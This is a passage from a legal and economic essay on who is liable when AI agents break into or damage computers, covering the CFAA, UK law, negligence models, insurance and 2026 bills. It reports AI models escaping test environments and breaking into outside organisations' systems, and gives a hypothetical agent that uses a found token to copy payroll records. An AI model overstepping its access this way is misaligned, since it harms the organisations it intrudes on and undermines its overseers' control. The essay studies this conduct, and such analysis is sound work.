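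| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss | None required |
| 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | The defendant obtains information | No damage required |

Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so deleting files counts. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk.

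None of these provisions covers a user who was merely careless about both the entry and the damage. Even section 1030(a)(5)(C), which requires no particular state of mind about the damage, requires the defendant to have entered the computer intentionally.

The damage provisions that require access, (B) and (C), also apply only to someone who had no permission to be in the computer at all, which excludes many agent accidents. If a client gives a freelancer a key and the freelancer's agent uses it to destroy the client's live database, neither provision applies, because the freelancer was allowed into the system. Unless the freelancer meant to cause damage, the client's remedy is a claim for breach of contract or negligence.

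### Entries the agent chose alone

Suppose an agent is fixing a failed software test when a login error stops it. It finds a colleague's token in an old file, uses it to enter the company's payroll system and copies salary records. The user has no right to see payroll data and didn't know the token existed.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent is a tool, so it cannot have accessed the payroll system itself. If it ran on the user's laptop, the vendor probably did not access the system either. That leaves the user, who did not intend to enter it, so quite possibly nobody has violated the CFAA. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. After the ruling, the answer may not matter, because the statute requires a person who intended the access, and calling the agent a tool does not identify one.

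The law firm Shumaker sees the same difficulty in any statute that depends on what a person "knows" or "intends", because courts must decide whose state of mind counts. Wu would look to the state of mind of the user who assigned the agent's task. This works if entering the system was part of the task, but it is harder to accept for the payroll system, because a user can assign a task without intending everything the agent does while carrying it out.

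#### The Morris worm

Prosecutors would probably cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security and meant the program to spread without disrupting anything. He misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the statute, as it then stood, required him to intend the unauthorised access but not the damage.

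Cohen and colleagues treat *Morris* as guidance for AI because the program in that case spread without further direction from its creator. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote update that unintentionally damaged a car's system.

Both cases show that a person can violate the CFAA through software that does something unexpected, but in each, a person had chosen the kind of entry that took place. Morris built his program to get into computers where he had no account, although he did not pick them individually. Porsche chose to send an update to its customers' cars. The user who asked for a software test to be fixed had not chosen any such entry.

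*Morris* fits some users much better. Someone who tells an agent to get into a rival's account "however you can" has decided on an unauthorised entry. Someone who sees that the agent is trying other people's passwords and tells it to keep going has made the same decision. The agent's freedom to choose its method is no defence in either case.

#### Foreseeability and wilful blindness

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), written a few days before the Ninth Circuit ruled, distinguishes three situations. If the user directs the agent to hack, the user has the required intent. If neither the user nor the developer could have anticipated the intrusion, intent is very hard to prove, although the firm notes that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly excessive permissions could affect the analysis. In the third situation, a user gives a broad goal to an agent known to be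 good at hacking, and the firm thinks a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation.

Foreseeability, however, is a concept from negligence law. A user can foresee that an agent might misuse a token without intending it to, just as a driver can foresee a crash without intending one. If foreseeability were enough, carelessness with an agent would be a federal crime under the CFAA, which is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's use of the rule of lenity.

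Alston & Bird also raises wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a court can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. A company that saw signs of break-ins and then switched off its logs would qualify. Most people who turn off permission prompts would not, because they do it to save time and think an intrusion is unlikely.

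Relying on wilful blindness is also a problem because it is a substitute for knowledge, and in 1986 Congress deliberately changed the standard for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate report explained that the access had to be the person's conscious objective. A court would have to stretch the doctrine to let wilful blindness substitute for that kind of intent.

A user who approved a prompt that read "log in to payroll with this token" has left good evidence that they intended the entry. A user in auto-approve mode never saw the command, which helps to show that they did not intend the entry, even though using that mode suggests carelessness in a negligence case. Someone who clicked "approve" without reading the prompt did not intend the entry either, but would have to persuade a jury of that despite the record of their approval.

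#### Removing safeguards on a connected system

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could face liability under section 1030(a)(5)(B) if it deliberately disables an AI model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. They consider this a plausible case of recklessness. It is plausible as a description of the company's attitude to risk, because someone who tells a capable model to exploit software flaws, knowing that the barrier around it may fail, could well be consciously ignoring a serious danger.

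However, recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. A prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and disabling a safeguard is not an entry. The argument would succeed only if a court treated the decision to launch the agent as an intention to enter whatever it later entered. *Morris* supports that reading for a program designed to enter strangers' computers, but not for one meant to stay in a laboratory.

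The firm advises companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it. Such a record could be evidence both that the company took the danger seriously and that it knew of the danger, so it helps the company only if the precautions were adequate.

### The July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. It blamed a configuration mistake that left some test environments connected to the internet. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

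In these tests each company was both vendor and user, and ran the models under its own control. The reasoning that protected Perplexity would therefore do little to help either company argue that it had not accessed the computers. Lack of intent is a much better defence. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that anyone at either company wanted a model to enter an outsider's computer, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access.

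Some experts saw the events as a feat of machine autonomy and others as "human hubris, not rogue AI", according to Cohen and colleagues, who think both descriptions support a CFAA claim. That seems doubtful. If the company's hubris was overconfidence in its barriers, it was careless or perhaps reckless, but that does not mean it intended to enter Hugging Face.

#### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, had already signalled more federal prosecutions. According to Cohen and colleagues, it directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases in which someone uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer". The order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or other unlawful purpose.

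An executive order cannot change the elements of a federal crime, and Alston & Bird notes that this one does not expand the CFAA. The order's use of "illegally" also assumes that someone has already violated the statute. The order makes prosecution more likely for a user who sends an agent to steal data. It may lead to an investigation of a user whose agent entered a system the user didn't intend it to enter, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

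#### The California suits

Two lawsuits against AI developers take other legal approaches, and no court has tested the allegations in either. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that the company "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360.

In November, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the July intrusion was one of many. It cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

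The complaint alleges that the models acted without human intervention. This helps show that the companies cannot control their products, but it would be awkward in a CFAA claim, which requires a human who intended the access. California's unfair competition law has no general intent requirement. It covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and courts can order a company to stop them. Private claimants cannot recover damages under it, so a successful claim would not compensate an organisation for the cost of an intrusion.

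### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it easier to connect a user with an agent's actions. Section 1 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data. It therefore covers a user who starts an agent for that purpose, regardless of whether the user or the software "accessed" the target. The prosecution must still prove that the intended access was unauthorised and that the defendant knew this at the time, so the Act makes it no easier to convict a user who did not know about the agent's actions.

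The intent can be general and need not target a particular computer or particular data. Someone like Morris, who releases a program to enter any machine it can, is clearly covered. The user whose agent found the payroll token is not covered, because that user did not intend to see payroll data or know that the agent was about to access it.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or data, and it expressly includes causing such an act to be done. Recklessness about the impairment is enough. The same standard applies to the section 3ZA offence of causing or risking serious damage, for example to human welfare. English courts apply recklessness subjectively, so the defendant must have been aware of the risk and taken it unreasonably. Both offences also require the defendant to know that the act was unauthorised.

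| | CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Computer Misuse Act, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Accessing a computer without authorisation | Doing an unauthorised act, or causing one |
| State of mind about the conduct | Intent to access | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised |
| State of mind about the damage | Recklessness | Intent or recklessness |
| Can the victim sue under the statute? | Yes, if the harm is serious enough | No express right |

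Section 3 concerns unauthorised acts rather than unauthorised entry, so it can apply to agents that already have some access. A freelancer who was allowed into a client's database could commit an offence in England by knowingly having an agent do something there that the client had forbidden, if the freelancer knew it might corrupt the data. This would probably not violate section 1030(a)(5)(B), because the client had let the freelancer in. A freelancer who had not thought about what the agent might do would not violate either statute.

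### What is left to negligence

Negligence law will therefore govern most unwanted intrusions by agents, if any law does. The Ninth Circuit's ruling left tort claims open.

Section 1030(g) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) bars claims "under this subsection" for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. A victim therefore can't use the CFAA to sue a vendor over a carelessly designed agent, but the provision does not bar state negligence or product liability claims. It also does not address how someone used the software. If a vendor disabled safeguards for a test, it might describe that as a design decision, while the victim would call it operation of the product. Winning that argument would gain the victim little under the CFAA, because careless operation isn't intentional access.

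The kind of loss involved is the harder problem. Suppose a freelancer's agent enters an accounting firm's server, though no one intended it to, and copies a folder. The firm spends $40,000 finding out what happened. The CFAA defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and restoring data, as well as revenue lost when a service goes down. If the freelancer had deliberately sent the agent in, the firm could recover the $40,000.

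Because the entry was accidental, the firm has to sue in negligence, where the economic loss rule normally excludes these costs. The duty to protect personal data that Pennsylvania recognised in *Dittman* does not obviously help, because the freelancer had never collected the firm's data. It may even hurt the firm, because the firm's own customers could use that duty to sue it. Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's property, requires an intentional act. The firm could argue that the intrusion damaged its computers, but copying a folder leaves them working as before.

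A stranger can therefore have to pay for an intrusion that the user could have prevented by keeping one token from the agent. Negligence law protects victims much better when the intrusion injures someone. If an agent looking for spare computing power shuts down a clinic's patient monitor, the injured patient has to prove that a reasonable user would have kept the agent out of the clinic's network, but not that anyone meant to enter it.

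## How fault rules change incentives for safe deployment

A rule that leaves a stranger to pay for an agent's intrusion also gives the user less reason to prevent the next one. Economists who study accident law judge rules largely by this effect on precautions. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should, within the limits of justice, minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. By that measure, a rule can fail by making people too careless or too careful.

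The user and the vendor of an AI agent can usually both take precautions against harm. The user decides what the agent can access, and the vendor sets its default behavior. A liability rule that gives one of them a good reason to take precautions can remove the other's reason to do so.

### A model with two precautions

Suppose an agent puts its own user's data at risk. The user can set up a sandbox, and the vendor can ship safe defaults, such as a delay before deletions take effect. The figures are illustrative and are in dollars per user per year.

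| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User's sandbox | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Vendor's safe defaults | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The liability rule determines what each party does, assuming for now that both know these figures and care only about their own costs, and that courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | User's choice | Vendor's choice | User pays | Vendor pays | Total |
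|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all losses | Sandbox | Nothing | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Strict vendor liability, no user-fault defence | Nothing | Safe defaults | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict vendor liability, careless users barred | Sandbox | Safe defaults | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Negligence on both sides | Sandbox | Safe defaults | 45 | 10 | 55 |

If users bear all losses, a user sets up a sandbox because it cuts their total cost from 100 to 70, while the vendor saves 10 by not shipping safe defaults. Strict vendor liability with no user-fault defence reverses these incentives. The vendor ships safe defaults to cut its total cost from 100 to 60, but the user won't spend 30 on a sandbox because they expect full compensation.

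When both the vendor and the user are held to a negligence standard, a court applying the Hand formula compares the cost of each precaution with the loss it prevents when the other is already in place. The sandbox costs 30 and prevents 35 in losses, while safe defaults cost 10 and prevent 25, so omitting either is negligent. The vendor would owe a careful user 40 if it left out the defaults, so it spends the 10. The user then has nobody to sue for the remaining loss, and uses the sandbox because its cost plus the remaining loss of 15 totals 45, compared with a loss of 50 without it.

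Strict liability can also reach 55 if it bars claims by careless users. In this model, precautions depend more on whether each party pays for its own carelessness than on whether the vendor's liability is labeled strict.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi often asked simply which party could avoid the accident most cheaply. Here it is the vendor, who can prevent $50 in losses by spending $10, while the user must spend $30 to prevent $60. Making only the vendor liable reduces the total cost to $60, and courts don't have to examine how anyone behaved. If trials about fault cost even $5 more per user per year, applying a negligence rule to both parties no longer has an advantage.

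The Future of Life Institute (2026) makes a similar argument for suing frontier developers, pointing out that they alone control the training data, testing and safety mechanisms. This argument is persuasive for a defect in the model, but much less so for a database key in a project folder, because the developer doesn't know the key exists.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. The vendor is best placed to do this for an automatic checker's miss rate, and the user is best placed to do it for the decision to give an agent access to a client's live database. An accident that involves both factors has no single cheapest avoider, which is a good reason to keep some liability on both the vendor and the user.

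### How much people use agents

A careful user can still cause a lot of harm by running many agents. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Negligence law controls care fairly well but is bad at controlling how much people do, because those who take reasonable care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen.

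Suppose an extra overnight run is worth $2 to a company but, even in a good sandbox, creates an expected loss of $3 for strangers. Under negligence, the company starts the run because it won't have to pay the $3, since courts in negligence cases seldom consider whether the run itself was worth its risk. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the loss, so it doesn't start the run.

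Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because a client who expects full compensation has less reason to limit the data it gives a freelancer whose agents might lose it. Shavell concluded that no liability rule makes both sides choose the right amount of activity.

This is a bigger problem for agents than for most tools, because one person can start a hundred of them in an afternoon. In the model, a negligence rule leaves the last 15 of expected loss with the user, so users who run more agents pay more. Strict vendor liability moves that loss into the subscription price. If the price is flat, someone who runs one agent a week helps pay for the losses caused by someone who runs fifty all night.

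### When users misjudge the risk

Liability is only one of the pressures on a vendor. A user who already has a sandbox would gain 25 from safe defaults that cost 10, so a vendor could profit by shipping them at a slightly higher price, even without the threat of a lawsuit. Concern for reputation can push a vendor to act even faster. Within days of the PocketOS founder's public complaint, Railway changed its API to delay deletions.

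Both pressures depend on users knowing the risk. Users who think the danger is a tenth of its true size would value the sandbox at 6 and the safe defaults at 5, so nobody would pay for either and the total would be 100. Leaving all losses on users is therefore risky, since most of them have never seen an agent delete anything important. Under strict vendor liability, the total is still 60, because the vendor knows the risk even if its customers don't.

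A vendor's incentive to provide safe defaults also depends on the kind of negligence rule. Suppose users never sandbox, whatever the law requires, and a jury would put 60% of the fault on a careless user and 40% on a vendor without safe defaults. In California, that vendor would owe 40, so it spends 10 on the defaults. In Texas, a user with 60% of the fault recovers nothing, so the vendor does not spend the 10, and the total cost is 100. The same happens in a contributory negligence state. Rules that bar careless users from recovering therefore protect vendors most when carelessness is most predictable, which is also when safe defaults would do the most good.

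### Mistakes by courts

A vendor can have reason to add safe defaults even if it would lose only some of the lawsuits over omitting them. If its users all sandbox, omitting the defaults exposes it to 40 in claims, so it will spend the 10 needed to add them as long as it expects to pay more than a quarter of those claims. If users win only one claim in five, it expects to pay 8 and skips the defaults. A liability cap has the same effect, because a vendor that owes $120 for a $100,000 loss pays only about 0.1% of it.

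Courts can also lead vendors to take too many precautions. Under negligence, a party that just meets the standard of care owes nothing, but one that falls just short may owe the whole loss, so a vendor unsure what the standard requires will tend to do more than it needs to. It might, for example, give its agent a checker that blocks so many legitimate commands that users turn it off.

Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers, so claimants would have to prove careless testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security. The model supports that expectation only if claimants can overcome the caps and the economic loss rule.

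### Losses that fall on third parties

If the agent deletes a stranger's data instead of the user's, and the economic loss rule bars the stranger's claim, neither user nor vendor has a financial reason to spend anything on precautions, and the total is 100. A client is better placed than a stranger because it can insist on a sandbox in its contract. Holding both user and vendor liable for negligence would bring the total back to 55, although the victim would still bear the remaining 15.

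The economic loss rule does have a defence based on incentives. Suppose the owner of the data can keep a backup for 5 that prevents nine tenths of any loss. The total cost, including the remaining loss, is then 15, far lower than the user and vendor can achieve together. An owner who cannot sue has a strong reason to keep the backup. Full compensation would weaken that reason unless the court reduced damages for owners who didn't keep one.

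That defence works for deleted files but not for leaks. It also fails for people whose records are on somebody else's server. A patient, for example, cannot back up a clinic's database or check which flag the clinic's programmer typed.

### Users who cannot pay

A $100,000 judgment deters someone who has only $20,000 little more than a $20,000 judgment would. The freelance programmer's $300 sandbox prevents $900 a year in expected harm to the client's $100,000 database. But if the programmer can lose only $20,000, the sandbox reduces their expected liability by a fifth of that, $180, and they would skip it if they thought only about money.

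People who can't pay for the harm they might cause have less reason to take care, which Shavell called the "judgment proof" problem in a 1986 article of that name. It affects strict liability as much as negligence, so switching between them doesn't solve it. American bankruptcy law makes it worse, because an individual can usually discharge a debt for negligence, though not one for wilful and malicious injury. Running the agent through a company with no assets protects its owners less than people may think. They aren't liable for the company's debts, but an owner who personally set up the agent carelessly is still liable for that.

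Making vendors liable as well is one partial answer, because they can usually pay. Insurance is another, if the user can get it.

### What insurers cover and require

The standard American general liability policy for businesses doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it usually wouldn't pay for a client's deleted database. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adds the broadest of these could refuse to pay even if an agent injured somebody. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted an even broader "absolute" AI exclusion for some specialist policies.

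Yao notes that other insurers have begun selling AI-specific liability cover, including a policy for small businesses that HSB, part of Munich Re, announced in March 2026. A general business policy may not cover agents, so users should check theirs before an accident.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to deploy agents safely, because someone who pays the same premium with or without a sandbox gains nothing financially by using one. Insurers can respond by charging less for safer set-ups or by refusing to cover riskier ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, ties its cover to an audit against its own standard for agents. Yao suggests that insurers could use interaction logs to set premiums, with surcharges for systems that let an agent drift from its task unchecked.

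These requirements work only if insurers check them. Cyber insurers commonly ask about backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A company would risk losing its policy in the same way if it told its insurer that every agent ran in a sandbox while its engineers used bypass mode on their laptops.

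### Harm nobody traces, and logs nobody keeps

Someone harmed by an agent may never find out that an agent was involved. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists this among the main obstacles to liability, along with products built by many companies and agents that delegate to other agents. A loss that can't be traced affects the vendor's incentives in the same way as a lawsuit the claimant loses. In the model, the vendor won't pay for safe defaults if claimants can trace fewer than a quarter of the losses.

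Fault rules can make it harder to trace what an agent did, because a log may be the best evidence against the person who kept it. For example, a log of an agent searching for passwords on Monday shows that its user could have known about the search by Tuesday. Careful users benefit from logs that prove the sandbox was on, but users who are unsure what their logs would show might prefer not to keep any. American courts can punish a party for losing evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but there is no general duty to create that evidence.

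Yao would hold poor or selective records against the developer or deployer that controls the logging. The court could infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable, or make that party disprove the claim. This works well against a company, but it would punish a hobbyist who has never opened a settings file more for ignorance than for concealment.

In aviation, American regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system that NASA runs. A similar policy for agent incidents would probably also have to limit the use of reports in private lawsuits, since most companies would mainly fear those. This limit would take evidence away from victims, but the policy would produce more information about how accidents happen.

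### Prompts that move the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes another way liability goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and its maker. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots had to fly the plane themselves. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although the design of the automation had contributed to their confusion.

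Fault rules can lead vendors to rely on permission prompts instead of safer defaults. Suppose a prompt costs the vendor 1 but cuts the expected loss only from 100 to 95, because users rarely read it. Safe defaults would cost 10 and prevent half the loss. If courts blame whoever clicked "approve", the vendor will choose the prompt. If users also trust the prompt enough to skip sandboxing the agent, the total cost is 96, made up of 1 for the prompt and 95 in expected loss. A court can prevent this by asking what the prompt would realistically have stopped.

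Vendors don't always use approval prompts to shift fault to users. Prompts annoy customers, and Anthropic has moved most of its users to an automatic checker. This makes it harder to blame those users for individual approvals, although Anthropic's American consumer terms still tell them to confirm actions.

Elish's idea is also easy to overuse. Blaming a user who left a live database key in a project folder is not scapegoating, because that user had real control over the risk. The useful test is whether the person had a realistic chance to prevent the harm, either at the prompt or months earlier.

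### Three proposals for a clearer standard

#### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao would judge developers by whether their agent gets confirmation before any high-risk action, shows how certain it is and where its information came from, checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keeps tamper-evident logs. Yao observes that Claude Code and Codex already restrict technically risky actions but lack checks at legally important moments, such as when the agent makes a large financial commitment or publishes a factual claim about someone.

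A user who knowingly turns on auto-approve mode may bear more of the fault, but only if their waiver of case-by-case approval was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. This condition addresses part of the crumple-zone problem, in which people are blamed for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A single click during installation wouldn't excuse the developer if the agent later defamed a stranger. Developers would therefore have a reason to replace one broad warning with narrower permissions.

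A court could check for these features without assessing the model's outputs, which Yao counts as an advantage. Such a check would also give developers a reason to add the features whether or not they work. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation requests and click through them, so a court would have to look at how often users refused requests as well as whether the requests appeared.

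Fault rules may also give users bad incentives. Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor works. By that reasoning, users could reduce their liability by supervising less. Yao limits this problem by letting courts assign fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority. That exception would have to cover many cases, because auto-approve mode is designed to grant broad authority.

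#### Liability that follows autonomy

In a brief, Interface proposes dividing agents into five levels of autonomy. At the two lowest, an agent performs narrow tasks under close oversight, and liability would stay mostly with the user. Responsibility would start to shift to developers and providers at the middle levels, and they would bear more of it at the fifth because users have little control. Interface expects this division of liability to encourage developers to build monitoring dashboards, approval steps for high-risk actions and emergency overrides.

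The model for this is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a car driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

The analogy has a serious weakness because an agent's user can raise its autonomy by typing a flag, whereas a car needs government approval to be legally self-driving. If liability followed the setting, turning on bypass mode would shift the cost of an accident to the developer just as the user removed the protections. Developers could shift the cost back to users by adding nominal approval steps so that a highly autonomous agent counted as supervised.

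One possible fix is already in the 2018 Act. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of a car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A similar exception for agents would leave users responsible for where they deploy an agent and which credentials they give it, and developers responsible for how it behaves there.

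#### Safe harbours

Omri Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) proposes predetermined levels of care for those responsible for AI-based robots. These might include monitoring the system, building in an emergency brake, and providing ongoing support and security patches. A defendant who failed to meet them would be liable, while claims against one who met them would be decided under ordinary tort law. Rachum-Twaig calls them "quasi-safe harbors" because meeting them would not give complete immunity.

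A list of sufficient precautions would help most where courts now have to guess. A freelancer who knew that a sandbox, a separate backup and a restricted key were enough could take those steps without worrying about what a jury might think. In the model, a list containing both the sandbox and the safe defaults gives the right answer at little legal cost.

But a list of precautions can be wrong from the start or go out of date. One that named "human approval of each command" in 2025 would have rewarded a precaution that later experiments found weak. Companies would also have less reason to look for better precautions. Meeting Rachum-Twaig's requirements only restores the ordinary rules, so companies would keep some of that incentive but have less certainty.

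Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* favours a more flexible version, based on British company law. In Britain, a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent fraud by someone acting for it, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures. The company has to work out which procedures are reasonable and has a strong reason to document them. The essay proposes applying this approach to AI companies, so that prosecutors would not have to fit an AI's conduct to a crime written for people.

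### The federal bills

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability for makers and users would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Ohm also thought state tort law could already achieve much of this.

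None of the main proposals appears to have become law.

| Proposal | Status | Users or deployers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Introduced September 2025, sent to the Judiciary Committee | Liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of a developer who cannot pay | Liable for careless design or warnings, broken express warranties and defective products |
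| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | The same duty |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 1, 2026 | Liable for reckless deployment that leads to hacking | Liable for lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | No new liability reported | Liable to third parties even if careful |

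The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would amend the CFAA and comes closest to making both developers and operators liable. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack; an operator would be liable only if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Roll Call describes the test for users as reckless deployment, which would also cover someone who suspected the danger and went ahead. Whether that person would be liable depends on the bill's exact wording.

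A test based on what operators know would reward those who avoid finding out what their agents do. A company that never reads its logs would face less legal risk than one that reads them and sees an agent trying other people's passwords. The developer's test avoids this problem because "should have known" covers a company that didn't look. Under either test, the bill would not cover a user whose only fault was leaving a token in an old file, or an accident that involves no hacking.

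Criminal penalties would affect even people who have no money to lose. 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face prison if their companies' products caused damage. Even a small risk of prosecution might deter a hobbyist more than any civil judgment, and could stop them from using agents for reasonable work.

The AI LEAD Act puts most of the burden on developers. Under its text (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a deployer who uses a product as its developer intended has neither modified nor misused it. If a vendor offers a bypass flag, a user who types it can argue that this was an intended use. The vendor would reply that it intended the flag only for isolated environments. State negligence law would still apply where it doesn't conflict with the Act, so a careless user could still be liable.

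The bill has no rule reducing damages for a claimant's own fault. If courts read it as excluding such a reduction, the model's result is 60, and if they apply state comparative fault, it can be 55. Another section bars enforcement of any term that unreasonably limits liability under the Act, which could restore the incentive that a $120 cap removes. Deployers would also have a reason to choose solvent vendors, because they could be liable in place of a vendor that can't pay.

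Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, Semafor, 2026). That would help third parties who have no contract through which to demand precautions. It would do little to encourage users to take care unless they remained liable too, or developers could recover part of the damages from careless users.

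The White House prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument is at least plausible when an agent injures someone. But if an agent deletes a customer's files, existing law often lets the creator limit its liability to a few hundred dollars, so the threat of a lawsuit is weak.

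On October 9 the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, warning that it would not tolerate delay. A company that complies may be giving evidence to the people who will sue it. Unless Congress settles how claimants may use those reports, the threat of liability will discourage the reporting that the order requires.

Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new AI legislation that includes company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes.
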